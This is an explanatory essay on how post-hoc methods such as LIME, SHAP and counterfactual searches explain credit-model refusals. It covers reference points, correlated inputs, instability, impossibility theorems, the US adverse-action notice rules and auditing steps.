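Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model curves sharply even near the applicant. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. That helps, but a formula can fit well and still contain an important error. The formula with 15 points per flag accounts for about 86% of the weighted variation in the predictions, yet it wrongly implies that a single flag raises an applicant's risk.

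LIME is more convincing as a tool for finding bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can spot this problem even if LIME ranks the words in the wrong order, but a lender has to get the order of its reasons right.

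### SHAP divides a gap among the inputs

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, each arrival raises the profit by an amount that depends on who is already there. An employee's share is the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival.

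For a model, the inputs take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$. Vertical bars mean the number of inputs in a set, and $n!$ means $n\times(n-1)\times\dots\times1$. $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction from adding $i$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

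The Shapley calculation for the example lender's applicant starts from someone with neither flag and adds the two flags in each possible order. If U is added first, the prediction stays at 5%, and adding H then raises it to 25%. If H is added first, the 20-point increase comes when U is added. Each flag's Shapley share is the average over the two orders, which is 10 points. These shares always add up to the actual gap between the two predictions, whereas the effects of removing or adding the flags one at a time may not.

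*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that only Shapley's rule for dividing a prediction among the inputs meets three conditions. The starting value plus the inputs' shares must equal the prediction. A missing input must get a share of zero. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share must not fall.

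They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values with one particular set of weights, which are highest for copies that keep almost all of the facts or almost none. With 15 inputs, a copy that keeps one fact counts about 1,700 times as much as a copy that keeps seven. Copies that keep everything or nothing have infinite weight, so the simple formula must match the model exactly on both. For the example lender, LIME's answer must therefore be 5% plus 10 points for each flag.

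### Compared with whom?

The three conditions settle how to divide a gap, but not which gap to divide. To calculate $v(S)$, the lender must put something in place of the inputs that are not in $S$. It takes those values from a reference point, which can be one person or a whole population. For the same refused applicant and the same model, SHAP gives these shares:

| Reference point | U (high balances) | H (short history) | Gap explained |
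|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither flag | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Applicant with U only | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Applicant with H only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All applicants | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

All four rows are correct. Compared with an approved applicant who also has high balances, the only difference is the short history, so H accounts for the whole gap. The bottom row uses the average over all four kinds of applicant, including those with both flags, for whom the gap is zero. The average prediction is 10%, so the gap in that row is 15 points.

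No reference point is neutral. Developers often use zero for every input, but what zero means depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that includes sex as an input. For the same man, sex gets a share of 0 if the data record men as 0, and −10 if they record men as 1, although the two versions make identical predictions. Using the average of each input avoids this problem in a linear model, but the reference person is then half male and half female.

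None of the rows shows that the two flags matter only together. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) proposes a version of SHAP that also gives shares to pairs of inputs. When the example applicant is compared with a clean file, each flag gets nothing individually and the pair gets all 20 points, which describes the model exactly. When the comparison is with the whole population, each flag gets 5 points and the pair gets 5. The pair's share shrinks because a random applicant may already have one of the flags, so adding only the other from the example applicant's file sometimes raises the prediction.

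### Why tree models allow exact calculation

A model with 60 inputs has far too many subsets to try them all, so for most opaque models, lenders have to estimate the shares from a random sample. The estimates vary from run to run, so two runs on the same neural network could rank two nearly equal reasons differently.

Trees are an exception. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a much faster method, TreeSHAP, which relies on two properties of boosted trees. First, a tree four levels deep checks at most four inputs on the way to any end point, so the other 56 have no effect on whether an applicant gets there. Instead of testing subsets separately, the algorithm goes down the tree once and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would lead to each end point. Second, the model adds its trees' outputs together, so an input's Shapley value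 for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, and the lender can explain each tree separately.

The computation grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ is the number of end points per tree and $D$ is the depth. For 500 trees with 16 end points each and a depth of four, $TLD^2$ is 128,000.

"Exact" means no sampling error. The contributions still depend on the reference point, and they apply to the sum of the trees, which in a default model is usually the log-odds. Contributions to log-odds are not percentage points, and averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging risks. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, which correspond to risks of 50% and 98%. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a risk of 88%, but the average risk is 74%. A lender that switches scales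 can therefore get different shares from the same model.

### When two inputs move together

The lender also has to decide whether the replacement values should be consistent with the rest of the applicant's file. Suppose the example lender adopts a new model that uses only U and predicts 25% if it is present and 5% if it is not. Half of applicants have both high balances and a short history, and the other half have neither. The average prediction is 15%, so the lender has to explain why a refused applicant's prediction is 10 points above average.

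The marginal form of SHAP fills in missing inputs from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the known inputs. Learning U raises the expected prediction from 15% to 25%, and learning H never changes it, so U gets 10 points and H gets none.

The conditional form uses only applicants who match the inputs already known. Everyone with H also has U, so learning H alone raises the expected prediction to 25%. Whichever flag is learned first gets all 10 points and the other gets none. Averaged over both orders, each flag gets 5 points, so H receives half the credit even though the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues report a real case in which a mortality model did not include body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

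People call both the conditional and marginal forms SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional form, then suggested treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation easier, which produces the marginal form. The two forms give the same results only if the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

The marginal form is suited to finding out which inputs the model's calculation uses. A US lender needs this form because the reasons it gives must be factors the model actually scored. With the conditional form, the lender in this example could falsely tell the applicant that a short credit history counted against them.

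The conditional form suits someone who wants to know what a fact about a person reveals about the prediction they will get. A supervisor who suspects that a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race could add race to the inputs being explained and see how much of the prediction the method attributes to it. The result would be useful because the model itself does not have race as an input.

The marginal form has its own weakness, which is that it runs the model on people who don't exist. In this example, it tests files with high balances and a long history, although no applicant has one. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that such tests can mislead because the model had little or no data from which to learn what to predict there. Three possible models show how much can depend on these imaginary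 files:

| Model predicts 25% if the applicant has | Marginal share of U | Marginal share of H | Conditional share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| H | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both U and H | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three models make the same prediction for every real applicant, so conditional SHAP gives them the same explanations. Marginal SHAP gives them different explanations, but the differences may come from an accident of training, since the data gave the lender no basis for preferring one model to another. The reason in the notice would then be faithful to the model but still depend partly on chance.

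For tree models, software can calculate the marginal form exactly. A faster method approximates the conditional form without a separate set of reference applicants. When a tree splits on a missing input, this method follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that took it. The approximation can be poor. For the model that uses only U, it would assign H a value of zero because no tree splits on H.

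### Counterfactual methods search for the nearest approval

A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change to the file that would reverse the decision. One way to write the search is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'\in A}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')<c$$

where $x$ is the applicant's file, $x'$ is an altered version, $f$ is the predicted risk and $c$ is the cutoff. $A$ is the set of files the lender will consider, and $d$ measures how far a file is from the original. A computer can try changes to one input, then to two, until it finds the nearest file that the model would approve.

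For the example lender's applicant, removing either flag is enough to change the decision. The two changes are equally small, so a program that returns only one picks it arbitrarily. The lender can avoid this by reporting both.

The set $A$ limits the advice to realistic changes. It can rule out changing a person's age or deleting a past bankruptcy, and it can allow a credit history to get longer but not shorter. It can also keep related inputs consistent, so that a lower card balance comes with a lower percentage of the limit in use. If the lender considers only changes an applicant could make within three months, it will probably have to drop H from the answer and tell the applicant to pay down the cards.

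Choosing $d$ is harder, because the inputs have different units. Suppose another applicant would get the loan if they used 60% of their card limits instead of 85%, or if their oldest account were 14 months older. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If card use typically varies by 25 percentage points and account age by 56 months, the distances are 1 and 0.25. The method will select the 14-month wait because its distance is smaller, even if the applicant could pay down the cards next week.

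Unlike SHAP and LIME, a counterfactual depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 4%, the example lender's search would find nothing the applicant could change. SHAP would still give each flag 10 points compared with a clean file, because it explains the prediction, not the refusal.

The two approaches can also give different reasons for a decision based on an ordinary scorecard. Suppose an applicant misses the pass mark by 10 points. Compared with a typical successful applicant, they lost 40 points for missed payments and 15 for card balances. Paying down the cards would be enough to pass, so a counterfactual could mention only the balances. But the missed payments lowered the score far more, and a US notice that left them out would probably be unlawful.

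### From contributions to a notice

The law gives lenders little help in deciding which reasons are principal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that neither the US statutes nor Regulation B defines "principal reasons" well. It adds that principal reasons are less precise than counterfactuals because they come from law, not computer science.

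The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods for producing reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average covers either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

When applied to a scorecard, the commentary's methods are a form of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. In a scorecard, that equals the applicant's points for that input minus the average points.

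Boosted trees have no separate score for each factor, so the lender needs the full Shapley calculation. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes choosing a reference point that the model would approve, then dividing the difference between the applicant's predicted default and the reference point's among the factors. The lender then has to turn the result into a few phrases an applicant can understand.

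Producing reasons usually starts with grouping related inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how Shapley decomposition can combine several measures of credit history into one factor, calculate a share for each factor and report the largest. Without groups, four versions of "late payment" could fill the whole notice. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, card limit and the percentage in use because the percentage is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create a file that no applicant could have.

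Grouping inputs can change their ranking. The example lender might split U into two flags, one for the balance and one for the percentage in use, and predict 25% only if both are present along with H. Compared with a clean file, the three flags then get 6.7 points each, which adds up to 13.3 for cards and 6.7 for credit history. But if the lender treats the card flags as one factor from the start, cards and history get 10 each. A lender that adds up the shares from ordinary SHAP software can therefore get a different first reason from one that groups the inputs beforehand.

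Grouping also makes the reason vaguer. When the card group has a large share, the lender cannot tell from it whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit, and has to look at the file again before writing the notice.

It then ranks the factors, ignores those that helped the applicant and keeps the largest few. The commentary discourages listing more than four, but it also forbids leaving out a principal reason. It gives no guidance for cases where the fifth factor is almost as large as the fourth.

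For some refusals, explaining the scoring model is not enough. If the lender automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy, it must disclose the bankruptcy as the reason, even if SHAP ranks it sixth in the scoring model. If an employee reviews applicants with borderline scores and turns one down, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

The choice of comparison group can affect an explanation more than errors in the model do. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files with a known true risk and declined the riskiest 20%. They compared each declined applicant first with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model treated most similarly to the applicant. Switching groups changed the largest factor for 32% of applicants. Replacing the model's predictions with the true risks, while keeping the same comparison group, changed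 it for only about 7%.

An interpretable model does not remove this choice. Suppose a scorecard has three characteristics and a pass mark of 100, and an applicant scores 75:

| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Card balances | 15 | 25 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 38 |
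| Total | 75 | 102 | 126 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant is 15 points behind on credit history and 10 behind on card balances, so credit history ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 18 points behind on credit history and 23 behind on card balances, so card balances rank first. People who narrowly pass also tend to have high balances, so the applicant's balances stand out less in the first comparison. The commentary allows both comparisons.

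The lender could list every characteristic if there were only three, but with twelve, the same kind of shift can push a reason from fourth place to fifth and off the notice. Two applicants with the same file could then receive different notices, both accurate, even though the lender knows every point exactly. One might start paying down a card while the other decides they can only wait.

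## When do post-hoc explanations misdescribe a model?

A post-hoc explanation misdescribes a model when it leads the recipient to believe the model behaves in a way it does not. Two notices about the same refusal can name different reasons and both be accurate, because they may compare the applicant with different people. Disagreement between explanations therefore does not prove that either is false, and an explanation can be consistent but still wrong.

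### Methods that disagree about the same decision

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

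Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on several datasets. The methods disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which have 20 inputs, than on the COMPAS data on reoffending, which have seven. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. They chose SHAP two-thirds of the time, though they were shown no evidence that it was more faithful.

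*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME explanations of a credit-risk model. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but ordered them differently. LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. These rankings cover the whole model, but if the same thing happened with a single refusal, a lender that lists four reasons would include home ownership with LIME but not with SHAP.

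LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same applicant and both be right. Suppose each missed payment lowers a score by 10 points and an applicant has exactly the average number of missed payments. LIME can report a drop of 10 points per missed payment, while SHAP reports a contribution of zero because the applicant is no different from the average. A lender makes an error when it prints either number under the heading "main reasons" without checking that the number supports that claim.

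### The same method, run again

The same explanation method can give different reasons for the same decision when it is rerun. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, each time with a new random sample of 100 people as the reference point. With one type of neural network and records of 45,000 borrowers, the top reason differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. With the same type of network and the German loan data, the usual top reason stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. A lender can't tell how stable its explanations are without rerunning the method on its own model.

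The contributions hardly changed. Several were probably so close together that small random variations reordered them. An applicant who saw the numbers would recognise a near tie, but a notice that lists only the top few reasons hides it. The reordering also affected predictions made with very high confidence.

A lender could easily make the answer repeatable by fixing the random seed, but this wouldn't improve the answer. Hwang and colleagues tried summarising the reference group as a few typical people. The runs then agreed much more closely, but the three leading inputs often differed from those calculated with the full training data. Using more reference people is slow. Even with 100, a single run of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

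*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Running LIME a second time changed the order of its reasons more than grouping people's ages into ranges did.

### Retrained models and near-identical applicants

Explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are closely correlated, no overall ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. If income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, some accurate models will rely mainly on income and others mainly on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model will therefore reverse when the lender switches from one kind to the other. Keeping the ranking fixed makes it false for one of them, and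 ranking the two inputs as equal makes it incomplete.

The effect is strong in boosted trees, because whichever of two correlated inputs the first tree splits on captures most of the information they share. Under Caraker and colleagues' assumptions, that input looks $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or about 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

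They recommend averaging the SHAP results of 25 or more retrained models and reporting inputs as tied when their order keeps changing. This suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general. But a US lender has to describe the model that scored the applicant, and the average may not describe any of the retrained models. The averaged explanation would be faithful if the lender also based its decisions on the average of the models' predictions, because the Shapley values of an average of models are the average of their Shapley values.

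*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the SHAP ranks of some variables varied widely in data on Taiwanese credit cards, and recommended extra scrutiny before a lender cites such variables in an adverse action notice. This scrutiny is sensible, but the lender cannot omit a variable from the notice if it was a principal reason for the decision under the model actually used.

Explanations for near-identical applicants can differ because the model treats the applicants differently or because the explanation method is unstable. Suppose a scorecard deducts 20 points if an applicant's oldest account is less than 24 months old. An applicant at 23 months loses the points and one at 24 months does not, so a faithful explanation has to change abruptly between them. A method that smoothed over the difference would look more reliable but be wrong about at least one of them. LIME,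 however, might give two near-identical applicants different reasons solely because of its random sampling. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the model itself.

### Why an exact attribution can still mislead

More computing or a fixed model would solve many of these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that remains even when the attributions are exact. They ask whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model would respond to a changed input, such as whether paying down a credit card would lower the predicted risk.

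In a small example, two models use only the percentage of the card limit in use. A quarter of applicants fall into each of four bands, and the cutoff is 10%.

| Card limit in use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 8% | 2% |
| 25–50% | 8% | 2% |
| 50–75% | 8% | 20% |
| 75–100% | 16% | 16% |

Both models predict 10% on average and 16% for an applicant who is using 80% of their card limit. Card use is each model's only input, so SHAP attributes the full increase of 6 percentage points to it in both cases. If the applicant pays the card down to 70%, model A approves the loan, but model B raises its estimate to 20%.

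Under the theorem's conditions, for any contribution assigned to an input and any model behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The contributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average over the reference group, and when a model adds up separate effects, each input's contribution must depend only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously over a range around the applicant's value, that some of the reference group lies just outside that range, and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend where needed, as ordinary neural networks are.

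It follows that no test based on the contribution alone is reliable. Take any procedure that reads the number and answers either "paying down helps" or "paying down hurts". Let sensitivity be its chance of being right about the worst-case model for which paying down helps, and specificity its chance of being right about the worst-case model for which paying down hurts. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

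$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

which tossing a coin achieves. Earlier work had shown that such methods can fail for people near the cutoff, where the right advice may switch direction. The new result applies to any applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models, since a worst-case theorem might apply only to unusual models that no lender would train. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and tested whether the explanations could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of random guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and a simple measure of the model's slope did much better on some tables but failed on others, and nothing indicated in advance where they would work. The experiments did not include boosted trees, which many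 lenders would use, so they do not show how often SHAP misleads about those models.

The 6 points in the example still correctly measure how far this applicant's card use moved the prediction from the average. They misdescribe the model only if someone reads them as advice, but an applicant told that "card balances" were the main reason for a refusal will very probably try to pay them down.

### What does an explanation rule out?

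Bilodeau and colleagues consider particular questions about a model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about how the model treats other people. Their definition starts with every model the recipient considers possible, which they call the class $\mathcal{F}$. Learning the prediction leaves only the models that agree with it, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Learning the explanation leaves only those that would also have produced that explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if, for a random group of people $S$,

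$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

Here $|_S$ means the sets of predictions the models can produce for that group. The condition requires some chance that the explanation rules out a set of predictions that was possible before. If it never does, the recipient learns no more about how the model treats anyone else than they could from the prediction alone.

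The example lender predicts a 25% risk for an applicant with high card balances (U) and a short credit history (H), and 5% for everyone else. A rival lender starts at 5% and adds 10 points for each flag, so it also predicts 25% for this applicant. With a clean file as the baseline, SHAP gives each flag 10 points in both models. If the applicant pays off the cards, the example lender's prediction falls to 5% and it makes the loan, while the rival's falls to 15% and it refuses again. The SHAP explanation rules out models in which U alone and H alone carry different risks, but the applicant can't tell from it whether paying off the cards would get them the loan.

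Using all applicants as the reference point does answer the question. Each flag in the example lender's model then contributes 7.5 points, so the average prediction must be 10%. An applicant who knows that there are only two flags and that the four combinations are equally common can work out that the other three predictions add up to 15%. Since the flags contribute equally, the predictions for U alone and H alone must be equal, and neither can be above 7.5%. Removing either flag is therefore enough to get the loan. The applicant can deduce this only because they know how small the model is.

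Günther and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, the common explanation methods are uninformative. Their results also cover anchors, which are rules such as "people with high balances and a history under two years are nearly always refused".

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the applicant's file | Any smooth function | The slope cannot change abruptly |
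| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one such tree per input | The model is a single tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or predictions change slowly and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
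| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | It is informative for all the types above |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its predictions for files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. If every input varies continuously, nobody else shares an exact value, so a deep enough tree can treat everyone else in any way that preserves the average without altering the explanation. Real credit files also contain flags and counts, whose values many applicants share, and the proof does not directly cover those.

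The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP describes them better than it describes any other kind of model. For each input, it gives the exact difference between the curve's height at the applicant's own value and the curve's average, but this does not determine the rest of the curve. A lender that uses an explainable boosting machine can publish the full curves, because the model's parts are readable.

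Counterfactual explanations can mislead because each one describes the model's decision on a single hypothetical file. An applicant told "You would have been approved at 60% card use" might still be refused at 59% if the model is complicated. The applicant would learn more if the lender could guarantee that no smaller change would have led to approval, but practical search programs rarely give that guarantee.

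Collecting explanations for any finite number of additional applicants does not help. This is true even if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider that controls both the model and its explanations can also produce harmless-looking explanations for a harmful model.

The definition is strict in two ways. First, it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, although people usually reason from what is likely, and a model trained on real loans is not an arbitrary function. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future work. Second, it does not count facts about a single file, because a random group will almost never include exactly that file. Yet such a fact can be all an applicant needs, if they can bring card use to exactly 60% without changing anything else and the lender keeps its model.

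### How far the replies go

A lender that uses boosted trees can calculate SHAP values exactly, which removes the variation between runs once the lender has fixed the reference group. The theorems still apply, because they assume exact attributions.

The guarantee for shallow trees has no practical value for a boosted model, even though each tree in the model is usually shallow. The guarantee applies to a single tree, and its proof relies on a group of people at least as large as the number of the tree's end points, which means 16 people for a tree four levels deep. A sum of 500 such trees is equivalent to one tree up to 2,000 levels deep, with as many as $2^{2000}$ end points. Shallowness alone also does not determine which way a prediction will move, since models A and B in the card example are both trees with at most two levels.

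Reporting interactions does more, because the refused applicant could then tell the two lenders apart. With a clean file as the baseline, the version of SHAP that gives separate shares to pairs would assign the example lender's 20 points to the combination of U and H, and the rival's to the two flags separately. But the explanations for models A and B would not change, because each model has only one input and therefore no interactions to report. With dozens of inputs, the same problem returns when effects need three or more flags at once, and a list of every pair would be no use to an applicant.

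Restricting the model addresses the limits set by the theorems more directly. If a lender guarantees that lower card use never raises the predicted risk, that rules out model B, and applicants know that paying down their cards won't raise their predicted risk. Limiting how fast predictions change also makes counterfactuals more useful. Suppose the predicted risk never changes by more than 1 percentage point for each 5-point change in card use, and the lender tells an applicant that their risk would be 6% at 60% use. With a cutoff of 10%, the applicant can rely on approval at any level above 40% and below 80%, if nothing else in the file changes.

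In both cases the explanation is useful mainly because of the guarantee, so the lender has to tell the applicant about it. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple. "Simple" here means well-behaved, which is a weaker condition than readable, so there may still be reason to use an opaque model. A neural network whose output cannot change quickly may still be far too complex to read. Boosted trees cannot provide this guarantee because their predictions move in steps, but they can guarantee that an effect runs in one direction.

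Bilodeau and colleagues suggest settling the question first, then running the model to answer it. If the applicant wants to know what happens at 60% card use, the lender can enter 60% and see the result. The theorems don't apply here because nobody has to infer the model's behaviour from a summary, but broader questions can require many runs.

It also forces the lender to decide what its explanation means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that a list of selected inputs can mean either that the result depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. The result for the example lender's applicant depended on high card balances, but those balances alone were not enough to produce it.

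### Does a faithful explanation help someone contest a decision?

Suppose the lender overcomes these problems and correctly tells the refused applicant that its model refuses people who have both flags. The explanation would be the same whether 25% of such people default, as the model estimates, or only 8%. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches do not use data on who repaid, so they cannot show whether the model's predictions are right.

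Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. The lender can misjudge the person, who would have repaid, or the evidence, because people with that record default less often than the lender's cutoff allows. If the example lender's estimate of a 25% default rate is right, 75 of the 100 people it refuses would have repaid, but every refusal follows from the evidence it had. If the true rate is 8%, all 100 refusals break the lender's own rule, and an applicant who could show this would have strong grounds for demanding the loan.

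Explanations usually support a much weaker conclusion than that the model is wrong about a particular applicant. In one of Freiesleben and colleagues' examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chance of approval. If larger loans are in fact riskier, the model must be wrong about somebody with a similar file. But it may still be right about this applicant, and the error may be too small to change anyone's decision.

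An odd reason can also be sound. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all give weight to some variables that have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose card balances grow between paydays as people spend, and only the debt that remains after payday predicts default. A good model will then adjust each balance for the number of days since payday. It subtracts little for someone who was paid yesterday, so "recent payday" could appear as a reason for refusal. The applicant could prove that the timing of paydays has nothing to do with default, but using it would still be justified because it helps the model estimate the debt that remains after payday.

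Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, provided applicants can choose some of them. Developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the person affected by a particular decision has to find any error in it, and usually sees only the changes the lender chose to report. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. The applicant in the lender example could then ask about each flag and learn that the two affect the decision only in combination. A woman who suspected discrimination could ask what would have happened to a man with the same record.

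The answer could be enough to get the decision reviewed, but no such test can show that an applicant would repay. The applicant needs evidence from outside the model to show that, and a faithful explanation can help them find it. If the reason is a short credit history, the applicant can check whether the credit bureau has missed an old account, or produce evidence the model didn't use, such as rent receipts. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to some of the evidence they need.

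## How does an auditor with access to the model test its explanations?

An auditor who can run a lender's model does not have to take its explanations on trust. If a notice blames card balances, the auditor can lower the balances in the applicant's file, run the model again and see what happens to the predicted risk. The auditor may work for the lender, an outside firm or a supervisor, but needs the model, the records of past decisions and the software that produced the reasons. (Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs can carry out some of the same tests.)

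A full audit has six steps:

1. Obtain the notice, the inputs the model received, the model version and the settings of the explanation software, and reproduce the decision.
2. Change each factor the notice names and check that the score moves as stated.
3. Change the factors the notice omits and look for any that would have reversed the decision.
4. Rerun the explanation software with other random seeds and reference points, and count how often the first reason changes.
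5. Run the software on a model whose true reasons the auditor already knows.
6. Scramble the parameters the model learned in training and check that the explanations change.

The auditor repeats steps 1 to 4 for a sample of applicants because those steps test individual notices. Steps 5 and 6 test the explanation method, so the auditor needs to repeat them only when the lender changes its model or software.

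### Reproducing the decision

The auditor needs the inputs the model received on the day of the decision, because a credit file changes every month. The auditor also needs the cutoff, the reference group, the random seed and the table that turns inputs into the phrases on the notice. If running the logged model version on the logged inputs does not reproduce the logged score, the later tests may be examining the wrong model. A lender that retrained its model in March and used the new version to explain a February refusal would fail this check, even if the reason looked sensible.

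Rerunning the explanation with the logged settings should also return the reasons on the notice. If it doesn't, the lender may have made a mistake when turning inputs into phrases, or a reason may have come from outside the model, for example from an employee who reviewed the case.

An auditor can reproduce a decision exactly even if it rests on false data, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. Reproducing the decision also relies on the lender's own logs. The auditor should therefore pick cases at random from the full list of refusals, rather than from examples the lender has prepared, and compare some of the logged inputs with the credit bureau's records.

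### Changing the named and omitted factors

Suppose the example lender refuses the applicant with both flags, U (high card balances) and H (short credit history), and the notice gives only "high card balances" as the reason. In step 2 the auditor removes U. The predicted risk falls from 25% to 5%, below the 10% cutoff, so the notice passes that step. In step 3 the auditor restores U and removes H, and the risk again falls to 5%. The omitted factor therefore mattered as much as the named one, which step 2 alone would not have shown.

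| Reason on the notice | Step 2: change what it names | Step 3: change what it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | No effect, as income is not an input | Removing either flag reverses the refusal |
| High card balances | 25% falls to 5% | Removing H reverses the refusal |
| Short credit history | 25% falls to 5% | Removing U reverses the refusal |
| Both flags | 25% falls to 5% for each | Nothing left to change |

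The notice with both reasons passes, but it would also pass if the lender's model simply added 10 points for each flag. The two steps check the reasons but not how they combine, which a US notice does not have to explain.

The size of the change will not always match the number the software reported. Removing either flag lowers the example applicant's risk by 20 points, which is twice the flag's SHAP share measured against a clean file. This difference does not mean the notice is wrong.

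Changing factors one at a time can also make a true notice look false. Suppose a lender predicts 25% for anyone with either or both of two flags. If an applicant has both, removing either one leaves the prediction at 25%, so a notice that correctly lists both would fail step 2. The auditor has to remove them together. *ReSS* (2026), which concerns models that write out their reasoning about a table of data, describes two tests on groups of inputs. One sets every input the reasoning mentions to "unknown" and measures how much accuracy falls. The other does the same to every input the reasoning does not mention, to see whether the remaining inputs are enough. In a credit model, a missing record can itself raise or lower the score, so it is safer to substitute the values of a typical approved applicant than to use "unknown".

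If a model has sixty yes-or-no inputs, an auditor can test every change to one or two of them in 1,830 runs per notice, or about 550,000 runs for 300 notices, which is little work for a computer. These tests would still miss the causes when a refusal has three, each sufficient by itself, because removing any two would leave the third.

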